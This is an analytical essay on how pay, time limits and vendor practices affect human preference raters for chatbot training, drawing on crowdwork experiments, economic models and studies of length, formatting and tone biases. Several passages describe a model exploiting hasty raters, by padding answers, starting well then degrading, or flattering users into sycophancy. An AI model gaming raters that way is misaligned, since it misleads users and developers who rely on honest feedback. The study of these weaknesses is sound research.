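Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme was supposed to supply Google with specialists. Internal documents obtained by Inc. indicate that contributors flooded the programme with spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning generated by ChatGPT, between March 2023 and April 2024. Landymore summarises Inc.'s findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. A former manager of a review queue said that nobody verified the degrees that clients required, and that Scale's allocation team once placed 800 spammers in the manager's group. Former contractors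 said that many spammers still got paid, and that some who were caught came back by using a VPN to disguise their location.

Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. That reply mainly concerns whether Google received the spam, which the workers' accounts don't settle because they describe what came into Scale's queues. Google could have checked its deliveries, but outsiders can't. The documents also describe spam in written work, and it is unclear how much of the programme consisted of comparing answers.

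Chatbot use is a more recent problem and harder to detect. One contractor on OpenAI projects told Cox in September 2026 that people use AI "all the time" and that companies constantly remove them for it. The contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, which could mean 2% or 20%. Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts prohibit language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

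An internal document tells reviewers who look for AI use to judge the overall pattern of the work and not to use automated detectors, which it calls unreliable. The signs they look for include repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast completion. Project Lily's written critiques give reviewers prose to inspect, but when a rater only clicks on answer A or answer B, speed is the main clue left. An hourly rater can hide even that by waiting before submitting, and earns more for doing so.

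Researchers can disable copying and pasting, show prompts as images, or tell workers not to use AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that, in earlier work, such steps reduced AI-assisted answers but didn't eliminate them. Much of that evidence concerns workers who write free-text answers, and it doesn't show how often people who compare chatbot responses use AI.

Some quality checks may favour raters who use chatbots. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recruited 165 American crowd workers to classify texts that other people had already coded. It gave workers only 20 texts per task to limit fatigue and disabled copying and pasting. The crowd workers still agreed with the human coders less than language models did. A worker who secretly copied a model's labels would probably have looked more reliable than an honest colleague. Classifying texts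 by a codebook differs from choosing the better of two answers, but a vendor that scores raters by agreement could face the same problem. The developer would then pay human rates for AI feedback that it could have bought directly for far less.

### What vendors add

Vendors can also find people whom a developer would struggle to recruit for a few weeks' work. Dermatologists can earn $250 an hour through Mercor, and Bianet reports that the company claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. That figure measures only how selective Mercor is, and applicants with doctorates complain online that they can't tell why it rejected them. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* argues that expert datasets from companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing are one large reason models keep improving. If so, the data is valuable to developers, though much of it consists of worked problems and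 example answers rather than preference ratings.

A short time limit can also do less harm when the rater is a specialist. A tax lawyer may spot an error in two minutes that a generalist would miss in twenty. Outsourcing could therefore improve ratings even when the vendor sets strict timers, because a developer that hired its own raters might set the same timers and find less qualified people.

Surge AI makes the strongest claim to compete on quality. *Surge Displacing Scale in RLHF*, an investor research note from Sacra, says that developers specify the kind of rater they want, and Surge tracks agreement scores and automatically reassigns weak work. It cites reports that Surge has won business from OpenAI and Anthropic, apparently taking Anthropic's from Scale. Developers that use several vendors can compare the work they receive, so their choices are some evidence for Surge's claim. But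 they also had other reasons to leave Scale. Meta bought 49% of the company, which made it less attractive to Meta's rivals, and Google stopped working with Scale after the deal.

Sacra gives no error rates and no comparison of the two vendors on the same tasks, and agreement scores can't replace either. A developer could run a fair test privately by sending identical comparisons to both vendors without telling the raters, then having experts judge the answers with no time limit. Surge's claim is plausible, but its choice of customers and its description of its own system don't establish that its raters read more carefully.

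### Pay is missing from published papers

Academic papers have not filled this gap. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study, by some of the same team, of a sample of papers that applied machine learning to Twitter data. Among papers that reported a new dataset labelled by people, about 75% gave some information about who the labellers were and 55% gave the number of labellers. Only 11% released the dataset, and none reported how much crowd workers earned.

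That sample predates ChatGPT and covers a single field, so it can't show how often today's preference datasets report pay. It does indicate that researchers seldom recorded pay when preference rating became a large industry. To judge how carefully raters could work, a reader would also need to know the time limit, the length of the answers and what happened to raters who ran over. Without these details, a reader may not be able to tell whether a dataset came from hurried raters. If datasets reported them along with pay, researchers could test whether slower, better-paid raters favour long answers less.

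## How pay and time limits affect careful work

Most of the evidence that pay and pace reduce how much raters read comes from experiments on other kinds of work, because developers seldom see how raters work and published datasets seldom record what raters earn. Researchers have varied the pay of factory workers, envelope packers and people doing small online jobs, and have limited the time people had to judge newspaper articles. None of these experiments had people compare two chatbot answers. A simple model of a rater's earnings helps show which results should apply to that task.

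### What careful reading costs a rater

A rater on a piece rate earns

hourly earnings = tasks per hour × pay per task × chance that the vendor accepts the work

Suppose a vendor pays $3 for each comparison it accepts. A careful rater takes ten minutes per comparison, while a rater who skims takes four and has slightly more work rejected.

| | Careful rater | Skimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 10 | 4 |
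| Tasks per hour | 6 | 15 |
| Share accepted | 98% | 90% |
| Rejections per hour | 0.12 | 1.5 |
| Earnings per hour | $17.64 | $40.50 |

The skimmer earns $22.86 an hour more than the careful rater, even though the vendor rejects five times as large a share of the skimmer's work. This difference already accounts for the $3 lost on each rejected task. For careful reading to pay as much as skimming, each rejection would have to cost the rater another $16.57 ($22.86 divided by the skimmer's 1.38 extra rejections an hour). Without that added penalty, the two would earn the same only if the vendor accepted just 39% of the skimmer's work. A check based on agreement between two raters could hardly be that strict, because even random answers would match a colleague's half the time.

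Losing access to work could be the missing penalty. A one-week lockout at Appen could cost a rater $420.50, so a rejection that raised the chance of a lockout by four percentage points would cost about $17 in expected pay. But the threat of a lockout encourages care only if lockouts follow poor work. The lockouts Stackhouse described followed slow work, and penalizing slow work makes skimming more attractive.

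Raters also act on the rejection rate they expect, which may be wrong. A newcomer who thinks the vendor will reject 70% of skimmed work expects to earn $13.50 an hour by skimming, so they read carefully. After skimming on a few bad days without consequences, they may realise that the true rejection rate is 10%.

With hourly pay and no target, both raters earn the same, so they have less reason to hurry, but the pay doesn't give them a reason to read carefully. A rater who finds the work tedious could skim each comparison in four minutes, wait six, and submit at the careful rater's pace.

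### Rewarding speed when care is hard to measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), studies jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure well. In their model, the worker divides effort between the parts, and the employer pays according to imperfect measurements of the results. They show that a reward for one part also changes how much attention the worker gives to the others.

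A small version of the model has two kinds of effort. Let s be the effort a rater puts into speed and c the effort put into checking, each measured from the level the rater would choose on a flat wage. The vendor pays b for each unit of speed and, through spot checks, k for each unit of checking. Suppose the extra effort costs the rater

s²/2 + c²/2 + sc/2

The last term makes the two efforts compete: the more a rater does of one, the more costly the other becomes. A rater who maximises pay minus this cost chooses

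s = (4b − 2k)/3 and c = (4k − 2b)/3

Raising b, the reward for speed, by one unit raises speed by 4/3 and lowers checking by 2/3. If the vendor doesn't reward checking, k is zero and any reward for speed pushes checking below its flat-wage level. To hold checking steady, the vendor has to raise k by half as much as b. Without the term that makes speed and checking compete, checking would depend only on k, and a speed bonus would not reduce it. This competition is hard to avoid in rating because time spent checking one comparison can't be spent on the next.

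Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when an employer has a good measure of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. The harder it is to measure one activity, the weaker the reward should be for anything that competes with it for the worker's attention. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would draw effort away from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. A rating vendor faces a severe form of this problem because it can count tasks exactly and at no cost, but must pay someone else to check an answer to find out whether the rater checked it.

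The argument for a fixed wage assumes that workers put in a reasonable amount of effort without extra pay for it. If raters paid by the hour would do almost no checking on their own, paying them by the piece can't reduce their checking by much.

Another remedy in the paper is to split the job, giving the parts that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. Google has claimed that some Bard raters judged only tone or presentation. That arrangement would fit this approach if other people checked the facts and did not work under the same pressure.

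### Windscreens, factories and envelopes

In Edward Lazear's well-known study of a car-glass company, workers' performance improved significantly when the company switched from hourly wages to paying for each unit installed, as Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) recount in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*. Quality held up too, which seems to contradict the multitask prediction, but Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012) point out in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* that the workers knew the company would fine them for poor workmanship. In the earnings model, this fine is a substantial cost for each rejection. A badly fitted windscreen may also leak and bring the customer back, whereas a careless comparison of two answers usually leaves no evidence of the carelessness.

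Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, ran a closer test in Chinese factories. They gave workers a bonus for quantity and hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. Managers saw only the quantity, much as a vendor might see only how many ratings each person completes. Workers whose base pay was a flat wage produced much more, but the quality of their work fell sharply. Workers whose base pay was already a piece rate produced only a little more, and the bonus did not affect their quality.

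Workers on piece rates may already have given up most of the care they weren't paid for, so the bonus could reduce it only a little further. If the same is true of raters, a speed bonus does the most harm when a vendor adds it to an hourly wage. Outlier's reported bonus for completing 200 tasks in a day could have this effect on raters who otherwise earn by the hour. The factory experiment also suggests that comparing a piece rate with a piece rate plus a bonus will understate how much less careful workers become when they move from an hourly wage to a piece rate.

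Al-Ubaydli and colleagues found the opposite in their own experiment. They hired temporary workers for two days to prepare fundraising letters for a charity. One group earned $9 an hour, and the other earned $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope, which came to about $10.60 an hour. Workers had to match each letter to its address label, read the letter to see which materials belonged with it, and check the address against a long list to avoid duplicates. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment, and the staff who checked every envelope for mistakes didn't know which group had packed it.

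People on the piece rate packed about 13 envelopes an hour, against 14 on the flat wage, but made fewer mistakes. Critical errors, such as sending one household's letter to another, fell from 0.034 to 0.003 per envelope, and errors in the address search fell from 0.49 to 0.20. The address-search result is more relevant to rating, because searching a long list, like fact-checking, is slow, dull and easy to skip.

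Al-Ubaydli and colleagues think the workers took the piece rate as a sign of close supervision. An employer who counts each person's envelopes can probably inspect them too. Gratitude for the higher pay could also explain the result, but after two further experiments, one of which tested that possibility, they concluded that beliefs about monitoring fit the data better.

The experiment is good evidence that piece rates need not make people careless, but it may not apply to experienced raters, for two reasons. The piece rate made up only about a quarter of pay and didn't make people work faster, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people hurry. Workers on a two-day job also have no time to learn what their employer fails to check. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues point to an earlier study of long-term employees in which the trade-off between quantity and quality did appear. A rater who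 has submitted thousands of comparisons without feedback is more like those long-term employees than like workers on a two-day job.

### Pay and bonuses in online work

In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts varied pay on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for money. Higher pay led people to do more tasks, but not to do them better. People who were paid more also valued their work more highly, so the larger payment may not have seemed generous. A quota, which paid people for finishing a set of items rather than for each item, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate. This quota had no time limit, unlike the throughput quotas that vendors set.

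Ho and colleagues got a different result on the same site. They asked 1,000 people to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, about the length of a long chatbot answer, to which they had added 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone got 50 cents. Some people could also earn a $1 bonus by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, some got the extra dollar regardless of how many they found, and a control group heard nothing about a bonus.

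People who could earn the bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than the control group, and so did people who got the dollar unconditionally. The conditional bonus was cheaper because many people didn't earn it, so the average payment was 97 cents instead of $1.50.

In another part of the experiment, Ho and colleagues told some people that they would receive their basic pay if they found just one mistake. The first mistake was in the opening lines, so this practically guaranteed payment. When no bonus was offered, people with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than people without it. Apparently, people without the guarantee read more carefully because they feared their work would be rejected, even though nobody had told them what standard they had to meet.

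Ho and colleagues build this into a model of how a worker chooses the quality of their work, q:

value to the worker = p × P(paid | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q)

Here p is the basic pay, b the bonus and c(q) the cost of working to quality q. The two probabilities are the worker's own beliefs. In this model, unconditional extra pay could help because the more a task pays, the more a worker loses if the requester rejects it. They suggest that earlier studies such as Mason and Watts's found no benefit because the tasks were easy or the instructions made the required standard clear.

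A follow-up further supports the role of beliefs. Ho and colleagues offered one group the bonus for finding five mistakes and another group the bonus for finding 25% of the mistakes that other workers found. The article had 20 mistakes, so the two targets were nearly the same, but the group with the vaguer target found 1.9 more mistakes. The locations of the mistakes showed that people with the five-mistake target hadn't stopped reading earlier. They may have read the same lines less attentively, in which case a vendor that tracked how far raters scrolled would not notice the difference.

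All of these people worked for a fixed sum per task, so the experiment can't show whether a piece rate is worse than an hourly wage. It does show that people on a piece rate read more carefully when they believe that missing something will cost them money. Raters who are confident the vendor can't detect skimming don't expect to lose money by it.

The size of the bonus mattered too. Adding a five-cent bonus to a 50-cent payment had little or no effect, and across the amounts tested, workers found 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar. Small bonuses may explain why Shaw and colleagues saw little difference between most of the 14 incentive schemes they compared in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011). Their bonuses were only three cents on a 30-cent payment. Accuracy did improve when they tied pay to how well workers predicted other people's answers. For preference raters,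 this scheme would have the same drawback as other bonuses based on agreement.

Bonuses also help only when extra effort can improve the work. In the proofreading task, people found 0.42 more mistakes for each additional minute they spent, and when spotting differences between pictures, they gave 0.17 more correct answers per additional minute. Bonuses improved results on both tasks. Ho and colleagues found no such link between time and quality when people transcribed handwriting or heavily accented speech, and bonuses did little to improve either. The handwriting was easy, with 95% accuracy in the control group. Accuracy on the speech was only 75%, but people who couldn't make out a word apparently gained little from spending longer on it.

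Extra effort helps with some rating tasks more than others. A wrong date in the fourth paragraph of an answer is like a spelling mistake in an article, and a rater who reads that far and looks it up will probably find it. A subtle error in a chemistry answer is more like hard-to-follow accented speech, and a reviewer who doesn't know chemistry may miss it even with more effort. Better pay or longer time limits might therefore have done little to improve the ratings of Google's reviewers when they had to rate prompts outside their expertise.

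Ho and colleagues also cite an experiment by Harris in which people judged the relevance of résumés. Performance bonuses raised both the quality of the judgments and the time people spent on them. Judging résumés is closer to preference rating than proofreading is, and the result supports the idea that bonuses can get people to read for longer as well as give better answers.

### Putting a clock on judgments

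Time limits can also appear to help. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) reported that limiting the time to judge a document unexpectedly improved the judgments. Crowd workers read a description of what someone was searching for, then graded the relevance of a news article or similar document on a four-point scale. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well these grades agreed with earlier ones from information-studies students. Kappa is zero when agreement is no better than chance and one when it is perfect.

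*Crowdsourcing Relevance*, Maddalena's doctoral thesis, describes four experiments in more detail. In the first, American and Indian workers made 3,200 judgments with no time limit. The median judgment took about 13 seconds, enough to read about 54 words at an ordinary speed. Workers spent no longer on long documents than on short ones, which suggests that most of them did not read to the end. Agreement was highest for judgments that took about 5 to 25 seconds. Some of the slower workers were probably doing something else at the same time, though others may have been struggling with a difficult document.

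Judgments were worse under a very short time limit. When American workers had three seconds to view a document, the kappa for the pooled judgments of five people was 0.39, compared with 0.52 when they had 15 seconds. Workers always saw the three-second documents last, after some practice, so the order is unlikely to explain the drop.

The evidence that a time limit improves judgments is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the third experiment, workers had up to 15 seconds to judge each document from the first experiment. Agreement with the students' grades was practically unchanged, at 0.49 for Americans and 0.50 for Indians, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 without a limit. Maddalena reports a larger gain when he compares the workers with a second set of expert labels, from 0.28 to 0.38 for Americans. But the 0.28 appears to describe individual judgments and the 0.38 pooled ones. His table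 gives 0.34 for Americans' pooled judgments without a limit, so comparing pooled judgments in both conditions would cut their gain from 0.10 to 0.04. It would also eliminate the gain for Indians.

Agreement improved most clearly in the fourth experiment, reaching 0.61 among Americans with a 30-second limit. But workers in this experiment also could not answer until the 30 seconds were up. They had spent a median of 13 seconds on a document without a time limit, so they now saw it for more than twice as long. The gain could have come from stopping slow workers from idling or from making hurried workers wait.

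The figures are also noisy because they come from only 40 documents. Agreement among Americans fell from 0.61 at 30 seconds to 0.54 at 37.5 seconds, but it was also 0.54 at six seconds. The researchers held total viewing time constant at 150 seconds, so they pooled 25 people's judgments at six seconds and only three people's at 50. When they used three people at every limit, agreement rose until about 30 seconds and then levelled off, so 30 seconds seems to have been about enough for this task.

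### When a limit removes idle time and when it removes checking

A time limit harms careful work when it is shorter than the time the task needs. If a rater takes 15 minutes on a task that needs 10, a 12-minute limit removes three minutes of idling, while a five-minute limit removes all the idling and half of the work. Neither limit affects a rater who already skims the task in four minutes. Only a minimum time, like the one in Maddalena's fourth experiment, could slow that rater down.

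Raters can usually tell whether an article is about a topic from its headline and opening paragraphs, so a 30-second limit leaves out little that would change their judgment. Checking two 500-word answers with ten claims each takes about 14 minutes by the earlier estimate, so even a five-minute limit cuts about nine minutes of checking.

Applying one time limit to tasks of different lengths can cut both idle time and necessary work. Suppose half of a rater's queue is short comparisons that need two minutes but usually take six, and the other half is long ones that need 14. A five-minute limit saves a minute of idling on each short comparison and removes nine minutes of work from each long one. If the vendor mostly spot-checks the short ones because they are quicker to check, it will see faster ratings and no loss of quality. The loss will be in the long comparisons, where developers most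 need a person to read the responses.

Annotators who are paid per item earn more per hour by finishing each one early, whatever the time limit. Giving them more time without changing how they are paid may therefore lead to little extra reading.

### Satisficing in surveys

Survey researchers have long dealt with satisficing, in which people give an acceptable answer with little effort. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, argue that people who label training data may do the same. They describe four stages of answering a question: understanding it, retrieving the relevant information, forming a judgment and choosing a response. People can skip stages. For example, a preference rater who understands the prompt but only glances at the two answers before clicking on one has skipped most of the second stage, which in this job is reading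 and checking.

Eckman and colleagues say that pay, task design and working conditions all affect labels, and that repetitive annotation work can be even more vulnerable than surveys. Their argument is largely an analogy with surveys, and they don't measure how much satisficing a given pay rate causes. The analogy also suggests that pay alone doesn't explain skimming. Survey respondents satisfice when nobody pays them by the question or times their answers, so boredom and fatigue would probably lead some raters to skim even on a good hourly wage.

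Some signs of satisficing in a survey don't measure skimming. Someone who ticks the same box all the way down a page may be careless, or may hold the same opinion about everything on it. Response time is a closer measure if it is adjusted for the amount of text. Eckman and colleagues recommend recording each person's time on each item, any revisions, and how confident the person was. Researchers could use those records to compare reading speeds directly under different pay rules.

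The form that raters fill in can also affect their labels. In one experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, the share of "offensive language" labels ranged from 52% to 59% across five versions of a labelling task. A difference of that size between two vendors could easily be mistaken for an effect of pay. To isolate pay, an experiment would have to give both groups the same instructions and the same screen.

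### From short tasks to long answers

The closest evidence on longer reading is *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026). Its 393 participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read a set of documents, make a decision about a civic problem and write an essay justifying their choice. Some of the documents were less trustworthy than others or conflicted with one another. Some participants could use a chatbot at the beginning, some throughout, some only near the end and some not at all.

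Among people who started without the chatbot, those with 30 minutes wrote substantially better essays and remembered more of the documents, so the short limit evidently prevented some useful work. The effect on raters would probably be smaller, because the essays also took time to write, while a rater may only have to click on an answer. But weighing conflicting sources resembles checking a long answer much more than deciding whether an article is about a topic does.

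More time did little to help people who had the chatbot from the start. If raters secretly use chatbots, as contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox, a vendor could double its time limits without getting more careful judgments. Participants rated their own critical thinking about the same in every condition, even though their performance varied. Raters may therefore be wrong about whether they can work well within a short limit.

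Results from shorter tasks should carry over best when the task depended on finding errors scattered through a text. Ho and colleagues' proofreaders needed to read the whole article, and a fact-checker has to do the same and then look things up. Longer answers should increase the effect of pay, because a rater can save more time by skimming them. If the careful rater in the earlier example needed 20 minutes per task and the skimmer still took four, the careful rater would earn $8.82 an hour instead of $17.64, while the skimmer would still earn $40.50.

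The relevance experiments are a poor guide to rating long answers because their workers could often judge a document from its opening. Maddalena also notes that time limits may suit general topics better than technical ones. Some comparisons of chatbot answers are just as easy, such as when the first sentence of one answer shows a misreading of the question, and a short limit does little harm in those cases. Estimating how common they are would require measuring how raters read model answers.

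Most of these experiments also miss how pay changes who does the work over months. They assign people to a pay scheme for a few minutes or days, while raters on the job can choose to stay or leave. When skimming pays more than twice as much as reading, careful raters have good reason to quit and skimmers to take on more tasks. In the earlier example, if equal numbers of careful raters and skimmers worked the same hours, the vendor would get five skimmed comparisons for every two careful ones. If half of the careful raters then left, the ratio would rise to five to one without anyone changing how they read.

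## Which surface cues raters rely on, and whether pay explains it

Rushing raters makes a model exploitable only if, instead of guessing, they rely on cues that they can see without much reading and that a policy can learn to produce.

### What each cue costs to notice

| Cue | What a rater must do to notice it | Why it often goes with quality | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Glance at the screen | A complete answer needs room | The extra text is padding |
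| Formatting | Glance at the screen | Headings and bold text make an organised answer easier to follow | A model can add them to a disorganised one |
| Confident tone | Read a sentence or two | People who know a subject tend to hedge less | A model can state a falsehood as firmly as a fact |
| Agreement with the user | Read the prompt and the answer's conclusion | Users are often right | The user is wrong |
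| Fluency | Read a paragraph | Clear prose takes a human writer some knowledge and effort | Nearly every model writes fluently |

All five cues take little effort to judge compared with checking facts. Agreement with the user takes the most reading to detect because the rater has to know what the user believes. Haste should therefore increase reliance on length and formatting more than reliance on agreement. A very rushed rater might not notice that an answer flatters the user.

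Fluency probably separates good answers from bad ones less well than it used to. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found grammar and spelling mistakes in under 1% of model answers, too few to study further. But polish can still sway people. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific text that a language model had improved, mostly because they found it clearer and more exciting. Since clarity is a real merit, that preference may not be a mistake.

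### When a shortcut is sensible

Suppose the longer of two answers is the better one in 70% of comparisons. A careful reader picks the better answer 85% of the time from reading alone, and a skimmer 60% of the time. If length and reading err independently, a rater can combine them by adding log odds:

- length: log(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85
- careful reading: log(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73
- skimming: log(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41

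When a careful reader prefers the shorter answer, that judgment outweighs the length cue, 1.73 to 0.85, so they should choose the shorter answer. A skimmer's impression has a weight of only 0.41, less than the 0.85 for length, so a skimmer who wants to be right will pick the longer answer every time, even when the shorter one seemed better.

Suppose the two answers are equally good but one is padded. Careful readers split evenly between them, while these ideal skimmers all choose the padded one. Real raters are less consistent, but the example shows how raters who read less can rely more on a cue even when they are trying to do well.

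The shortcut works only while longer answers tend to be better. Suppose a policy learns to pad good and bad answers alike, until padding determines which answer is longer in half of all comparisons. In those comparisons, the longer answer is better only half the time, so the overall figure falls from 70% to 60%. Length is then worth 0.41, no more than a skim. Once padding determines which answer is longer in every comparison, length is worth nothing. Raters are unlikely to notice the change, because they seldom learn which answer was better and they carry over habits that worked with an older model.

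### What raters read before they choose

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how people read while they compared chatbot answers. They blurred the text so that participants had to move the mouse over words to reveal them, and logged how long the cursor stayed on each word. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs of answers, each judged by three people. The team recruited 300 native English speakers through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and gave each of them $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs.

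Participants were paid a piece rate. A typical trial had 300 to 350 words, and participants spent a little over 300 milliseconds on each word of the answers. If they read the prompts at the same speed, ten pairs took about 17 minutes, so they earned roughly $10 an hour, excluding time spent on the tutorial.

Participants read the beginnings of answers and skipped more words toward the end, especially in the answer they went on to reject. On average they read 55% of the words in the answers and 59% in the prompt. These figures understate how much they read, because people's eyes pass quickly over words like "the" and a word counted only if the cursor stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds. That participants skipped more words near the end is better evidence that they often decided before they had finished. Stopping early can be reasonable when an answer starts badly, but it also means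 that a policy can lose little by producing answers that start well and then get worse.

Other behaviour looks more careful than one would expect under a piece rate. Participants earned nothing extra for going back to the prompt or an answer after leaving it, but they did so in 54% of trials. They re-read their chosen answer in 38% of trials and the rejected one in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last, perhaps to confirm the choice before submitting it.

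Several features of the study may have encouraged this care. The instructions asked participants to read both answers carefully, and participants almost certainly noticed that the software was tracking their mouse. The answers were also short, about 270 words per pair, and the team excluded the longest 10% of items. Raters working for a vendor may see answers several times as long.

### Why slower readers agreed less

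De Langis and colleagues found that raters who disagreed with each other had read more slowly than raters who agreed, the opposite of what one might expect if careful reading produced better judgments. The disagreeing raters spent an average of 338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315 for the agreeing raters. They were also more likely to have gone back and forth between the two answers. Both groups covered practically the same share of the words, 57% and 58%.

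De Langis and colleagues read the slowness as a sign of uncertainty. The difficulty of the items could produce that pattern even if reading slowly improves judgment. In this invented example, slower reading raises agreement by five percentage points on easy pairs and on hard ones:

| Pair | Reading | Judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Fast | 400 | 80% |
| Easy | Slow | 100 | 85% |
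| Hard | Fast | 100 | 50% |
| Hard | Slow | 400 | 55% |

Over all 1,000 judgments, raters agree 74% of the time on the fast ones and 61% on the slow ones. Raters slow down on hard pairs, where they disagree anyway, which is the only reason slow reading looks harmful. Comparing raters on the same pair would remove much of this effect, for example by checking whether the dissenting rater read faster or slower than the two who agreed.

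The fast raters may have agreed because they shared a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer. So the similar word coverage shows that skipping didn't make people disagree more, but skipping may still be harmful. The dataset includes both reading habits and choices, so researchers could check whether people who skipped more also chose the longer answer more often.

Response times are also hard to interpret because, according to earlier findings, people often choose faster when they have a stronger preference. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) build on these findings in *ResponseRank*. They warn that some raters are quicker than others and that complex tasks take longer, so their method compares each choice only with similar ones, such as the same rater's other choices. It trains a reward model to put a wider gap between two answers' scores when the rater chose quickly.

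With simulated response times, the method matched an ordinary reward model using 61% to 83% of the data. But response times were not a useful signal on MultiPref, a real dataset with ratings from 227 crowd workers. These workers also had to say how strong their preferences were and justify them, and Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this extra work obscured how long they took to choose.

A rating may be fast because the choice was easy or because the rater only glanced at the answers. A vendor that discards its fastest ratings could therefore lose many of the clearest comparisons. But if a developer gives fast ratings extra weight, and a rater starts choosing the longer answer at a glance toward the end of a shift, the reward model will learn those choices as strong preferences.

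### Biases in paid ratings

The clearest measurement of a cue hiding errors comes from Hosking and colleagues. They instructed several models to answer in a cautious tone, in an assertive tone, or with no instruction about tone, and hid the instructions from the crowd workers who looked for errors. They also checked a sample of the answers themselves. Leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, the shares marked as factually wrong were:

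| Tone of the answer | Marked wrong by crowd workers | Marked wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As answers became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowd workers reported fewer. The crowd workers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it for assertive ones. Length probably explains some of the difference in actual errors, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers also knew what they were testing and admit that their labels weren't strictly unbiased, but their labels for the assertive answers would have to be very wrong to account for a gap of 22 percentage points.

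The crowd workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked for errors, and their median pay came to over £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical worker finished a pair in less than three minutes, though the task required reading two answers, looking up the facts and checking for several other kinds of error. The hourly figure is high partly because people worked quickly, so the study can't show how raters behave when they have no reason to hurry.

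An experiment in the same paper suggests that attention checks don't catch this problem. One group of workers marked errors, and another scored the same answers for overall quality from one to five. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Yet when the researchers included answers to the wrong question as an attention check, workers scored them below the other answer over 97% of the time. Noticing that an answer is off topic takes a few seconds, so raters can pass this check without checking any facts.

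Hosking and colleagues found that overall scores rose with length until answers became repetitive. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, though this may be because good answers sound more assertive.

Evidence on agreement with the user is less direct. Hosking and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that training models on preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. That result links sycophancy to preference data, but it doesn't show that raters' haste causes it. Raters may like agreement for the same reasons users do, and agreement takes more reading to notice than length does.

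Length also affected the judgments of workers with more time. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) collected 90,000 judgments of model answers in ten Indian languages from people working for Karya, a self-described ethical data company. Karya paid 10 rupees per judgment, or about 120 rupees an hour at roughly five minutes each. Watts and colleagues say Karya pays several times India's minimum wage. In the comparisons, workers also recorded a spoken reason for each choice and could declare a tie.

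Raters still slightly preferred longer answers. This preference grew with the difference in length until the difference passed 100 words, then shrank, possibly because very long answers contained gibberish. Answers were limited to 300 words each, so five minutes should have been enough to read both, though not to check everything in them. Raters were still paid a piece rate, which might explain the bias, but not by forcing them to work at an obviously impossible pace.

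Raters' apparent preference for longer answers may not be a bias. In *JudgmentBench*, about 66% of the above-chance advantage of human preferences was associated with length. But the better answers in that dataset also tended to be longer, so annotators who read every word would have produced a similar association. The paper warns against treating the whole figure as length bias.

### The same preferences without a piece rate

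Visitors to public comparison sites have these preferences too, although they aren't paid by the task, which is evidence against piece rates as the cause. Compar:IA, which the French government runs, shows people two anonymous answers to their own question and asks which they prefer. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes from the site. They adjusted for which models had written the answers, so a strong model that uses a lot of bold text would not by itself create the result.

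Answers with more bold text, greater length or more varied vocabulary tended to win modestly more often. Against an otherwise evenly matched answer, one with one standard deviation more bold text would win about 52.6% of votes. The same difference in length corresponds to about 52.0%, and in vocabulary variety to about 53.9%. Length mattered much more among shorter answers, where one standard deviation corresponds to about 59%. Expanding a brief answer probably adds something useful more often than extending a long one.

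Nobody paid these voters by the task or timed them, and they had asked the questions themselves, so they had a reason to care about the answers. Similar patterns appear on LMArena, a larger site of the same kind. Zilinskas and colleagues describe a 2024 analysis by Li and colleagues in which adjusting for length and formatting changed the site's model rankings.

AI judges also rely on surface cues, even though they are unpaid, have no shift to finish and process the whole text. This makes pay look like an even weaker explanation for human raters' reliance on them. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), two judges built on the Gemma and Qwen models strongly preferred longer answers, and instructions meant to reduce length bias left at least 97% of their decisions unchanged. All four judges in that study also preferred answers with more diverse citations, and did so more strongly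 than people. In PARIKSHA, GPT-4 favored longer answers almost as much as the human workers did.

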